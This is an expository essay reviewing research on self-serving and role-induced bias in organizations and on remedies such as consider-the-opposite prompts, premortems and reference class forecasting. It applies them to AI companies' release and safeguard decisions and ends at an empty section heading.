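# Organizational debiasing practices against interest-driven belief, and how well they work

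## How an organization's interests shape what its members believe

Organizational debiasing practices are procedures for correcting judgments that lean toward the interests of the organization making them. A manager can carry out some of them alone, for example by writing down the case against a plan or looking up how similar plans turned out. Others need people the organization does not control, such as outside reviewers. AI companies have a use for these practices because the people who judge whether a new model is safe to release usually work for the company that will earn money from releasing it.

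These practices address interest-driven beliefs, which are sincerely held but lean toward what benefits the holder or the holder's organization. Holding such a belief is different from lying, because the holder thinks it is true. Penalties or sworn statements may stop a sales director from promising a delivery date she knows the product will miss. But if she has convinced herself that the product will ship on time, she will willingly sign a sworn statement saying so.

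How people invest their own money can help show whether they believe what serves their organization or merely say it. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013), an economic analysis of collective denial, cites a study by Cheng and colleagues of the American housing bubble of the 2000s. Mid-level managers in mortgage securitization, which packages home loans into bonds, were more likely to buy a house at the peak than real estate lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and they were slower to sell as prices fell. People who were merely talking up the market would not have invested this way. However, people who were already optimistic about housing may have chosen to work in the industry, and ruling that out requires an experiment that assigns interests at random.

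### The motorcycle case

Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and colleagues (1993), in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, did this with a lawsuit over a road accident. Later experiments reuse their case file, which Stark and Milyavsky (2019) describe in detail in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*. Jones, a motorcyclist, is suing Johnson, a driver who hit him from behind at an intersection with poor sight lines, for $100,000. No witness saw the collision. Johnson admits to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether this had impaired him. Jones may have entered the intersection carelessly, and under Texas law he gets nothing if his share of the fault exceeds Johnson's. The physical evidence is inconclusive, and Jones's claim for pain and suffering looks inflated given the medical evidence.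 The file runs to 27 pages, and sensible readers could reach very different figures from it.

The experimenters gave the same file to 80 undergraduates and 80 law students and randomly assigned each to play Jones or Johnson. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a guess at what the judge had awarded and a settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. A guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, which was meaningful because the whole negotiation was over $10.

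The pairs then tried to settle. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) gives the bargaining rules that go with the file. The two sides have 30 minutes and submit sealed offers every five minutes. If the offers overlap, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each side pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. If they never agree, the judge's figure applies.

On average, the students playing Jones predicted an award $14,527 higher than the students playing Johnson did, and their figure for a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. The actual award was $30,560, so the randomly assigned role shifted predictions by nearly half that amount. (The students believed that a retired Texas judge had set the award, but according to Stark and Milyavsky, it came from an expert with civil litigation experience.) The further apart a pair's figures were, the longer the two took to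 settle and the more likely they were not to settle at all.

The self-serving gap is the difference between the average estimates of two groups given the same evidence but opposite interests. It can be measured without knowing the right answer. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, explains that a single prediction cannot reveal a bias when the truth is unknown. But the true odds are the same for everyone, so if two randomly formed groups differ systematically, at least one of them is wrong. The gap does not show which one. For example, the plaintiffs may have been far too optimistic and the defendants accurate. Most organizations cannot measure their own gap because they have only one side, with no second team that sees the same test results but profits if the launch fails.

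The basic effect has been replicated, though one study found it weaker for predictions than for judgments of fairness. Spamann cites a 2019 laboratory replication by Hippel and Hoeppner. Stark and Milyavsky gave the file to 468 law students at twelve American schools, with the sums raised by half for inflation. They cast the students as lawyers rather than parties and offered prizes of up to $100 for the best guesses. Among students who received no debiasing prompt, the gap in fair settlements was $16,351, similar in effect size to the 1993 result. The gap in predicted awards was only $8,172, with a little over half the earlier effect size, and was marginally significant. Too many details had changed to attribute the drop to any one of them. One plausible reading is that interests distort forecasts less because forecasts can be checked against an answer, unlike judgments of fairness. If so,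 that is bad news for organizations, because "acceptable risk" and "ready to ship" are much more like "fair".

Field evidence suggests that experienced professionals are also prone to self-serving bias, though none of it comes from random assignment. A 2008 study of about 2,000 California civil trials, summarized by Stark and Milyavsky, found that 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down a settlement offer better than what they got at trial. The lawyers' years of experience made no difference to the error rate. These rates cover only cases that failed to settle, so they overstate how often lawyers in general get it wrong. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, also review a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, which found self-serving bias in which other districts each side treated as comparable when arguing about pay.

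### Motive or preparation

The obvious explanation for the gap is that the students came to believe in a high or low figure because they stood to gain from it. Engel and Glöckner (2012) tested this in *Role-Induced Bias in Court* by removing the motive. They asked 149 students in Bonn to act as interns for the prosecution or the defense in a criminal case about money stolen from a company safe. Each student spent 20 minutes outlining the argument for the assigned side. After the role ended, the experimenters asked how a real German court had decided the case and offered €5 for the right answer, which was the only payment that depended on what the students did.

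The students were still biased, with 64% of the mock prosecutors predicting a conviction, compared with 50% of the mock defenders. A second experiment with 92 students offered a €100 prize, paid out in one case in ten. The gap was about the same size (56% compared with 40%), but the result is statistically weak because the sample was so small.

Engel and Glöckner also recorded which pieces of evidence the students looked up, and how they rated each piece before and after. The two sides searched similarly, and the gap between them came from how they weighed the evidence rather than from differences in search. Students lowered their ratings of the evidence against their side and rated the evidence for it about the same as before. Once a reader has fitted the evidence into a story, the story reinforces itself, and the reader reinterprets awkward facts to fit it.

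It should therefore matter when people learn which side they are on. Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe a 1995 variant of the motorcycle experiment that varied this timing. Some students learned their role before reading the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and written down both figures. The experimenters reasoned that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made. Babcock and colleagues concluded from this work that the bias causes negotiations to fail, rather than merely accompanying failure.

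Spamann cites the bias's persistence as a reason to call it "role-induced" rather than "self-serving" or "motivated". Spamann's law students argued one side of a mock Supreme Court case. Some had first seen the materials only 40 minutes earlier. Over half of those who argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the respondent. A reminder to answer as a neutral observer had no detectable effect. Spamann adds that the mechanism matters little in practice, since the lawyer's prediction is wrong either way.

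The cause of a biased belief matters a good deal for how to correct it, even if it doesn't change the damage. If the cause is motive, rewarding accuracy or removing the bonus should help. If the cause is preparation, a manager who has spent six months building the case for a product will go on believing in it after she gives up her bonus. The organization then has to change how she weighs the evidence or bring in someone who never built the case.

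Preparation and motive each seem sufficient to bias belief without the other, and employees are generally subject to both, so no single remedy is likely to be enough. Engel and Glöckner show that preparation can bias belief even after the motive is gone. Bénabou cites an experiment by Mayraz on the effect of motive alone. Subjects were assigned to be buyers or sellers at a future price, and their only task was to predict that price. They earned money for accuracy, but their predictions still varied with what they stood to gain.

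In both Bonn experiments, the slower half of the students showed no significant bias. Engel and Glöckner had not predicted this, and they could not tell whether reflection removes the bias or less biased people take longer.

### When denial spreads through a group

Colleagues in an organization have a stake in the same outcomes. Bénabou built a model to work out when one member's denial of bad news makes others more likely to deny it too.

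The members of a group share a project, and all of them see the same good or bad signal about its prospects. Each member either accepts bad news or explains it away, then decides whether to keep working. Each later receives a payoff that depends partly on their own work and partly on everyone else's. Until then, they feel hope or dread about the outcome, so denial is tempting because it makes the wait more pleasant. But a member in denial wastes effort on a project they would otherwise have dropped.

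Suppose a member's colleagues ignore bad news and carry on with a project. If the project is still worth something, their misplaced effort leaves her better off than the news alone implied. This makes the truth easier to face, so denial limits itself. Bénabou's example is a bank whose staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages through a mild recession. If the project does harm in bad conditions, as when a bank keeps accumulating subprime loans, her colleagues make the situation worse. Accepting the truth now means accepting the damage they are adding as well as the original bad news, so she has more reason to deny it, and denial spreads. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It differs from herding, in which people copy others who may know something they don't, because everyone in this model has seen the same signal.

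A group can get stuck in either shared realism or shared denial when the following condition holds:

(chance of bad news) × (project's value in good conditions − its value in bad conditions) < (share of each member's payoff that depends on others) × (harm the project does in bad conditions)

In an invented example, the chance of bad news is 20%, the project is worth +1 in good conditions and −2 in bad ones, and 80% of each member's payoff depends on the others. The left side of the condition is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the right side is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the condition holds. Over some range of how much people care about hope, the same people with the same evidence could therefore end up as realists or as deniers. If the project is worth −0.2 in bad conditions instead of −2, the two sides become 0.24 and 0.16, and the condition fails. The group then has only one possible outcome for any given level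 of how much people care about hope.

Organizations appear especially prone to interest-driven belief when they work on new and complex technology that usually succeeds but carries a small chance of disaster, or when they are hard to leave because members have tied their skills, pensions or reputations to them. A frontier AI company fits the first description, and quite possibly the second.

In the model, beliefs also spread mainly from managers to workers. Managers' denial harms workers much more than a worker's denial harms managers, so workers tend to adopt their leader's realism or denial and have little influence in return. The model also explains why a group might commit to safeguards in advance. Before any bad news arrives, members of a group prone to harmful denial are better off with whistleblower protections and appointed devil's advocates (people assigned to argue against a proposal,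 whatever they believe), but once the news arrives, they may all prefer not to hear it.

It is unclear how much of this happens in real firms. Bénabou acknowledged that no formal study of motivated belief at the level of a firm or market yet existed, and relied on case studies and official inquiries into NASA, Enron and the banks. Because those cases ended badly, we cannot tell from them how often groups with the same incentives stayed realistic.

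### What a remedy can change, and what counts as success

An organization can try to reduce interest-driven belief by changing how people reason, what information they have, who makes the judgment, or what that person gains from it. A consider-the-opposite prompt, which instructs people to write down reasons their own position may be wrong, changes how they reason. A record of how similar past projects turned out changes the information they have. An outside review changes who judges. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat changed what the auditors gained by altering who chose and paid them.

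The first two mostly work against one-sided preparation, and changing what the judge stands to gain works against motive. Giving the question to someone else can address both, provided the new person doesn't acquire the same stake. If Bénabou is right about hierarchies, it also matters a great deal whose reasoning changes, since a junior analyst who becomes more realistic will have little effect on a chief executive in denial.

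A debiasing practice can succeed by changing beliefs, changing decisions or improving outcomes. In the motorcycle case, the predicted award is a belief, settling is a decision, and the money left after legal fees is an outcome. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case changed all three in one experiment with business students, but there the steps follow each other within half an hour. In a company, one can easily change without a visible change in the next. A team can raise its estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 15% and still launch on the same day. Or it can sensibly delay a launch to avoid a rare accident and never find out whether the accident would have happened.

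Research is scarcest where organizations need it most. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two experiments tested what the paper calls debiasing, which uses training, warnings or feedback to change how the decision-maker thinks. Sixty-two tested choice architecture, which rearranges the options or the way information appears so that the better choice takes no extra effort. Six combined the two. Some experiments measured errors of judgment and others measured the choices people then made. These are the first two levels of success.

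Only two of the 100 experiments reviewed by Fasolo and colleagues looked at groups. Five of the 32 debiasing experiments took place in the field, compared with 22 of the 62 on choice architecture, and the debiasing samples were about a tenth of the size on average (232 people against 2,254). Fasolo and colleagues report that both approaches reduced every category of bias they looked at. This finding deserves less weight because they drew only on published work in journals of above-average influence, where failed interventions are less likely to appear. The review also covers over 40 kinds of cognitive error, many of which, such as misjudging how much stock to reorder, can occur without self-interest.

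Choice architecture is also harder to use when interest causes the error, because the person designing the choices must identify the less biased option and, inside a company, has the same stake as everyone else. Debiasing has a similar problem because it relies on biased people to correct their own judgment. None of the 100 experiments compared the two approaches directly, so it is unknown which handles this problem better.

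## Writing down the case against one's own position

In the simplest debiasing practice, one person working alone writes down the reasons her position may be wrong before she commits to an estimate. If Engel and Glöckner are right that preparing one side leads people to discount the evidence against it, she has already read most of what belongs on the list. Writing the list makes her look at that evidence again.

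Babcock and colleagues tested this on 98 MBA students, who played the motorcycle case in 49 pairs for points toward a course grade. All the students learned their role and read the file. In 23 of the pairs, the experimenters then used a consider-the-opposite prompt with both students. They told them that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so plaintiffs often win less than they expected and defendants often pay more. They then asked each student to list those weaknesses before predicting the judge's award. Neither the opponent nor the judge saw the list, so a student lost nothing by being candid.

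| | No prompt (26 pairs) | Prompt (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average five-minute rounds to settle (failure counted as seven) | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Average legal costs, both sides together | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Self-serving gap in predicted award | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The effects are large, but nine of the 26 pairs that did not write lists failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 that wrote them. With so few pairs, the true gap after the prompt could plausibly lie anywhere between about −$8,000 and $17,000, so it is too strong to say that the prompt eliminated the bias.

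Judging by the published standard errors, the two members of a pair still disagreed by about as much with the prompt as without it, but the plaintiff was now about as likely to have the lower figure as the higher one. That change would help an organization even if its members kept disagreeing as much, because errors in both directions partly cancel out over many decisions, while errors that all favor launching do not.

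It is less clear which part of the prompt caused the effect. The published article includes only the passage about weaknesses. Stark and Milyavsky quote a longer version from the original materials, in which the experimenters first described the bias and mentioned that plaintiffs' figures typically exceed defendants' by $20,000. A plaintiff who reads that can lower her estimate without rethinking anything. But Babcock and colleagues had earlier told disputants about the bias without asking them to list weaknesses, and this had no effect. The list therefore seems to matter, though neither team tested it without the warning.

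### Predictions improve, views of fairness do not

Stark and Milyavsky gave a slightly shortened version of the prompt to 236 of their 468 law students. These students wrote their lists before they predicted the judge's award or named a settlement they personally considered fair.

The prompt changed the $8,172 gap in predicted awards to a $3,065 gap in the opposite direction, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in fair settlements hardly changed, falling from $16,351 to $15,684.

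Stark and Milyavsky read the students' lists and found most of them sensible, so laziness doesn't explain this result. One student acting for the plaintiff noted that the plaintiff had not seen a doctor until months after the accident. Most students listed more than one weakness, and some listed four or five. The prompt worked about as well on students who strongly dislike ambiguity as on others, although these students were the most biased to begin with.

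The improvement in predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap without the prompt was only marginally significant, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the reduction was too. The contrast between the two questions is better supported, since a direct test of it was significant (p = 0.021).

One explanation for the contrast is that students are predicting someone else's decision when they estimate the judge's award, but choose their own standard when they decide what is fair. If the plaintiff waited months to see a doctor, the judge may well award him less, so a student who writes this down has a reason to lower her prediction. When she judges what is fair, she can concede the delay and still decide that it shouldn't count for much.

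When a company decides whether to release a new AI model, it must estimate how often the model will give dangerous help to malicious users and judge whether that rate is acceptable. The first is a question of fact and the second is a question of acceptable risk. A team that writes down the case against its model may honestly raise its estimate of the rate and then find the higher rate acceptable. More pessimistic estimates therefore don't show that the team's judgment of acceptable risk has become less self-serving. Asking people to write the opposing case is best suited to narrow factual questions whose answers will eventually come out.

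But if the prompt doesn't change views of fairness, it is odd that it helped so many of the MBA pairs to settle, because in the original 1993 experiment disagreement about fairness predicted failed negotiations better than disagreement about the award did. Babcock and colleagues reported the prompt's effect only on predictions, so it may have changed views of fairness too. They had also asked for a fair settlement "from the vantage point of a neutral third party", whereas Stark and Milyavsky asked for the student's own opinion. The first question is closer to a prediction, so the prompt might affect answers to it more. Stark and Milyavsky did not study their students' negotiations, so their experiment cannot resolve this.

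They suggest that describing the dispute as the other side sees it might work better for fairness. Earlier researchers had found that this reduced self-serving views about fair pay and about who contributed most to a group project. In negotiation, however, writing an essay on the other side's point of view did not work, according to Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, in which Loewenstein discusses attempts to remove the bias. The same article says that listing the holes in one's own case "helped a bit", a much more modest effect than in the 1997 results.

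### Lawyers with real cases

The students in these experiments had only just taken up their positions. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested the idea with 481 lawyers in 44 American states, each with a real case they expected to go to trial within six to 12 months. Each lawyer named a minimum goal for the case, such as an acquittal, and estimated the probability of achieving it or something better. The researchers asked some of the lawyers, chosen at random, to give reasons they might fail before making the estimate. After the cases ended, the researchers telephoned the lawyers and compared the outcomes with the goals.

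On average, the lawyers put their chances at 64%, and they met their goals in 57% of cases. The prompt made no difference to average confidence, which was 64.3% both among the 212 lawyers who gave reasons first and among the 269 who did not. Even allowing for sampling error, the published figures imply that the prompt lowered confidence by about four points at most, which is less than the lawyers' overconfidence of more than seven points.

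The lawyers may not have tried very hard. Eighteen of the lawyers asked for reasons declined to give any, but the researchers still counted them in the prompted group. Across the whole study, about four in ten of the lawyers who gave reasons gave only one. They mostly blamed the facts of the case or an unpredictable judge or jury, and only 3% listed the skill or preparation of the lawyers involved first.

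Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the goal the lawyers had named before listing anything acted as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. They also suggest that people resist the exercise more when they have invested more in the outcome. If so, this is a concern for companies, because a manager defending her own product is much more like a lawyer with a client than a student with a case file.

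Another possible explanation is that a litigator with a trial approaching has already thought about the weaknesses in her case because opposing counsel keeps pointing them out, so asking her to name one adds little. A product team usually has no opposing counsel and might learn something new from the same request. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The study shows why people seldom outgrow overconfidence. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as less experienced ones. When asked whether they had met their minimum goal, 66% of the lawyers said yes, although only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who fell short were pleased with the result. A lawyer who misremembers her target will not learn that she set it too high.

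### Premortems and contrary memos

Some organizations use heavier versions of the exercise, which make it harder to get away with a token list.

In a premortem, a technique popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, a team that is about to approve a plan imagines that the plan has already failed. Each member writes down why, and the team then compares the explanations. Because everyone has to explain the failure, nobody can simply answer "not much", as they easily could if asked what might go wrong, and nobody looks disloyal for naming a cause.

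Imagining a failure may make people think it more likely. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite several experiments in which merely imagining an event had this effect. But a vivid story of failure could raise the estimate whether or not the story is sound. They also cite Newby-Clark and colleagues (2000), who had people write pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks and found that their predictions of when they would finish stayed as over-optimistic as before. A premortem goes further by treating the failure as settled, but even a thoughtful list of causes may not change anyone's estimate. A manager could check this over a series of projects by having half the team, chosen at random, write down their estimates before the exercise and the other half afterwards.

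After the investment firm Finchwood Capital has researched a stock and decided to buy it, someone spends several days writing a contrary memo, with pages on why the decision is wrong. The writer then has to answer questions about it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Schlitz interviews Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, about the practice. Nemeth has little faith in people who play devil's advocate for ten minutes, but considers the memo about as close to a real dissenter as a firm can get by following a procedure.

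That is a plausible judgment, but no results back it up. When Schlitz asked how the process had influenced the firm's performance, Nemeth described the process without reporting its effect. The timing is also a concern. The MBA students wrote their lists before giving any figures, whereas Finchwood's author starts after the firm has decided, which is closer to the position of the lawyers who had already named a goal. The memo's strengths are the effort it demands and the questioning afterwards, which would expose a list with only one weak item. It takes several days of someone's time, which few decisions justify, though the release of a major product probably does.

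Companies also have to decide who reads the written case. Babcock and colleagues saw the list's privacy as an advantage because nobody could use it for tactical gain. People have reason to work harder on a memo that colleagues will read, but also to hold back, particularly if a court might see it or their manager is sponsoring the plan. A sensible compromise is for people to write private lists first, and for one of them then to defend a fuller version in front of someone who did not work on the plan.

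### Warnings, reminders and rewards

Many organizations try something easier, such as a slide about cognitive bias or an appeal to be objective, but these methods have a poor record. When Babcock and colleagues warned disputants about bias, the warning had no effect. The disputants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

With Spamann's reminder to answer as a neutral observer, the gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points, compared with 31 points among students who had prepared in class without the reminder. This is weaker evidence that the reminder failed than the full sample of 391 students suggests. Only the 153 students in the last two of six semesters had a chance of seeing the reminder, and only 51 of the advocates saw it. The margin of error on their gap was 26 points either way, so the results are consistent with the reminder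 helping a good deal or making things worse.

Paying people to be accurate has not removed the bias either. In Engel and Glöckner's experiments, the gap was no smaller with a €100 prize than with a €5 one, although students took almost twice as long to decide. But only one case in ten paid out, so a correct answer was worth about €10 on average with the larger prize. Every student in both experiments could win something, so the experiments can't show how large the gap would have been without a reward.

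In a third experiment, Engel and Glöckner replaced the money with an appeal to loyalty. They told 29 students making offers in a plea bargain that predicting the court's ruling correctly was in the interest of the side they represented. The mock prosecutors still held out for much heavier sanctions than the mock defenders would accept, and half of the defenders refused to offer anything. The sample was tiny, but the difference was very large. An executive who tells her staff that the company needs their honest opinion makes a similar appeal.

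All these remedies involve asking people for a better answer without changing how they arrive at it. Spamann points to one that does change this, in which Schweizer (2018) had people separately estimate each probability that went into a verdict, then showed them the overall probability their estimates implied. The gap between the two roles disappeared. Someone who wants a particular conclusion can still skew each estimate, but she has to do it several times and can't be sure what overall figure will result.

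### Training

A company can't remind its staff to look for contrary evidence every time they make a judgment, so it would help if they learned to do it on their own. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested a training game on students at HEC Paris, a business school. Each student spent 80 to 100 minutes playing an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbor. After each episode, the game gave students feedback on how biased their choices had been, followed by practice problems.

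Students took the test in an ordinary class, with different teachers and no mention of the game. Each student ran a motor racing team and had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The case is modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and it has no clear pattern. Students can see that failure is almost certain in such cold weather only if they compare it with a second graph, which shows the races in which the engine survived.

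In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72.2% of the 108 students who had not yet been trained made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had been trained. The paper's original abstract said that training made students 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but it now gives 19%, which matches the raw figures. Among students trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which was not significantly different from the 57% among those trained 11 days earlier.

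The students picked their own training dates, so this was not a randomized experiment, and more careful students may have signed up for the earlier sessions. The trained group scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, although the training itself could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues addressed this by comparing only the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, since these students should resemble each other more closely. The difference was larger in this group: 48% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 73% of the untrained.

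This is good evidence that training can carry over to a problem that looks quite different, but much weaker evidence about interest-driven belief. The students had no money or reputation at stake in the race, and went wrong mainly by stopping at the first graph. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a 2021 review, raises the possibility that they had learned one specific trick, looking for evidence that would disprove a hypothesis. That trick would get a biased manager to look at the second graph. But Engel and Glöckner's students had all read the evidence on both sides, and were biased in how much weight they gave it.

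## Starting from the record of similar cases

A person who takes the outside view of her plan starts from how similar past cases turned out, and only then considers what is special about hers. If she instead writes down the case against her plan, she is weighing the evidence about her own project from the start, with whatever bias she already has.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique. They take an "inside view", forecasting from the plan itself and the ways they imagine it unfolding. Because they neglect the statistics of similar past cases, their forecasts come out too optimistic. This error doesn't require self-interest, but a manager with something to gain has an extra reason to dwell on what makes her project special.

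Kahneman's own example, retold in McKinsey Quarterly, comes from a team he belonged to that was writing a curriculum. A curriculum expert on the team compared it with earlier teams and gave a grim forecast, which proved far more accurate than the team's own. Kahneman calls that degree of accuracy a fluke and claims only that well-chosen past cases give a roughly correct forecast.

### From twenty past projects to a date

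Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a reference class (the set of past cases to compare with), finds the distribution of their outcomes, places the present case in that distribution, and adjusts the result only for stated reasons.

Suppose an AI lab expects to finish a new safeguard in six months, and has records of 20 earlier safeguard projects. (These figures are invented.) It finished 18 of them, with overruns of −10, 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 130 and 170 percent of the planned time. It abandoned the other two, which count as the longest overruns.

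The median overrun is 50%, halfway between the tenth and eleventh projects. Six months plus 50% is nine months, so the lab has about an even chance of finishing by then. Sixteen of the 20 projects overran by 100% or less, so the lab has about an 80% chance of finishing within 12 months. Only three projects finished on time, so the team has about a 15% chance of meeting its own date.

The reference class has to include the abandoned projects. Without them, the median completion time would fall to about eight and a half months, and the forecast would leave out the one-in-ten chance that the safeguard is never completed.

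The team may object that this safeguard reuses a component that already works. That could justify an adjustment, and the lab can check it against the same records. If eight of the past projects also reused a component, and their median overrun was 45%, the median date moves from 9 months to 8.7. If the team has no evidence that reusing a component helps, the date should stay at 9 months. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, warn that adjustments without objective evidence can bring the optimism back.

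The lab must also decide how much risk of lateness it can accept. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes a similar choice for a railway initially estimated at £4 billion. Investors who accept a 50% risk of overrun should add £1.6 billion to the estimate, and those who accept only a 10% risk should add £2.7 billion. A lab that has promised to have a safeguard working before it releases a model should plan around the 80% date or later, because it would miss a median date half the time.

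### The evidence from large projects

Most of the data come from construction. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, nine in ten large infrastructure projects go over budget, and overruns have not shrunk in the 70 years for which comparable figures exist. In 2003 the British Treasury began requiring planners to correct for this by adding a percentage, called an "optimism-bias uplift", to a project's estimated cost. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) supplied uplifts for transport. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (Department for Transport, 2020) gave new figures from a much larger international sample. These figures compare final costs with the estimate at final approval, excluding any contingency.

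| Project type | Number of projects | Median cost overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% |
| IT systems | 5,303 | 0% | 50% |

Taking the outside view does not always mean raising the estimate. The typical IT project kept to its budget, and the risk came from the minority that went far over. The median also depends heavily on which projects someone has managed to collect, even in the field with the best records. In 2004, with 46 rail projects, the median uplift for rail was 40%. With 355 projects it is now 19%, although the 80th percentile has changed little, from 57% to 60%.

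*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examines whether forecasts improved after the Treasury required the method. The average cost overrun was 38% in a Treasury study of 50 earlier public projects and 5% among 39 British transport projects approved after 2003.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is. The earlier 50 were public projects of many kinds, but 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which overran by less anyway (Flyvbjerg's median uplift for them in 2004 was only 15%). Park also left out canceled projects, which include many of the worst.

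Park's comparison with the United States is more convincing because it compares each country with its own target. British officials aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of their projects did. American officials, who did not use the method, aimed for a 70% chance, and 53% of their projects stayed within budget. British budgets were therefore at least as reliable as officials intended, while American budgets were less reliable than intended. However, the two countries differ in other ways, and the gap between 62% and 53% is small enough to be due to chance.

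*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 studies by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, found mostly favorable but mixed results. Many of the favorable studies applied the method to projects that were already finished. In one unfavorable study, a researcher followed a Danish project costing billions of kroner and found that the method did not improve its cost estimates, because the people producing them were still pursuing their own ends. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite a 2017 review that found no statistically validated research on the method's effectiveness outside engineering, so applying it to AI safeguards requires extrapolation.

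Better forecasts also don't guarantee better decisions. An uplift raises the budget, so the project is more likely to stay within it even if nobody builds anything differently. All of Park's projects had been approved, so they can't show whether the uplifts stopped any bad projects.

One study in the review, of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, does address approvals. It found that reference class forecasting would have screened out some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and that the projects' overall economic performance would not have improved. All 57 dams were built, so these rejections are hypothetical. The equivalent test for an AI lab is whether pushing the safeguard back from six months to 12 also delays the release of the model that needs it.

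### "This case is different"

The planners of Edinburgh's tram line started from the record of similar projects but still arrived at a low allowance for cost overruns. In 2005 they classed the tram as a "standard" civil engineering project, which carried an uplift of 44%, compared with 66% for "non-standard" projects. The Treasury's data for the standard class covered three projects, all roads. The planners then cut the uplift to 24%, reasoning that they were managing their risks well, although only construction could show whether their measures worked. By the final business case in 2007 they had replaced the uplift with a 15% risk allowance, which they were 90% confident would be enough.

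The tram overran by 52% in real terms. Figures from 46 rail projects, available since 2004, showed that planners needed to add 57% to a cost estimate to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg compiled those figures, so he is not a neutral judge of planners who disregarded them, but his account of what the planners did comes from their own business cases.

According to *Chapter 21* of the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's report, the planners intended to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before the main construction began, which would have removed much of the risk. They did neither in time, but the risk allowance was still based on their doing both. When someone proposed adding £25 million for design changes, someone working on the project commented, "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE". The inquiry also found that nobody at tie, the company running the project, understood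 that it had to pay for design changes under its agreement with the contractors, so the optimism on that point, at least, appears to have been sincere.

Arguments over the class are hard to settle because a narrow class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer projects, which makes its figures less reliable. In the Department for Transport's data on IT projects, the median delay was 0% across 1,318 projects worldwide but 51% across 36 British ones. A British team could cite the worldwide figure to defend its deadline without saying anything false.

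The most direct remedy is for someone with no stake in the project to choose the reference class, preferably before anyone has proposed the project. *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) applies part of this remedy by telling public bodies to base the adjustment on their own average past errors, or on generic published values if they lack records. Edinburgh's planners also had published values, but they argued their way into a lower category, so an outsider needs to assign the category as well.

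Forecasters can also report several reference classes. If the team's date is early compared with all of them, there is no need to settle which class is best. Wide disagreement between the classes shows that the forecast is very uncertain. Finally, the organization can publish each class, each adjustment and the eventual result, so that after a dozen projects readers could see how often the claim "this case is different" turned out to be true.

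### Deliberate underestimates

Flyvbjerg and Budzier distinguish optimism, which they call self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. An uplift can correct optimism because an honest estimator doesn't change her estimate in response to it. But a dishonest sponsor who wants the final figure to be £100 million, and knows that reviewers will add 40%, will submit £71 million. The uplift is then too small, because it was calculated from past projects whose sponsors had no reason to make that allowance.

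Park reports that Flyvbjerg saw little potential for the method where political pressure is the main cause of error. Kahneman thought it would work there too if independent agencies did the checking, because the forecast comes from actual results. Park believes the British figures support Kahneman, but an average overrun reflects both honest and deliberate errors, so a drop in it doesn't show which kind fell.

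Forecasters can partly protect a forecast by not starting from the sponsor's estimate. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) allows them to record the total or unit costs of past projects instead of their overruns. A lab could likewise record how many months each past safeguard took, rather than how late it was. A manager could then no longer get an earlier forecast by promising an earlier date, though she could still understate the size of the work.

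Generous uplifts create a further problem, because project teams tend to spend whatever is in the budget. HM Treasury therefore advises that the organization should normally hold the contingency itself rather than give it to the project. A lab could do the same with time by giving the team the nine-month target and keeping the 12-month date for its own release planning.

### Finding a class for a new technology

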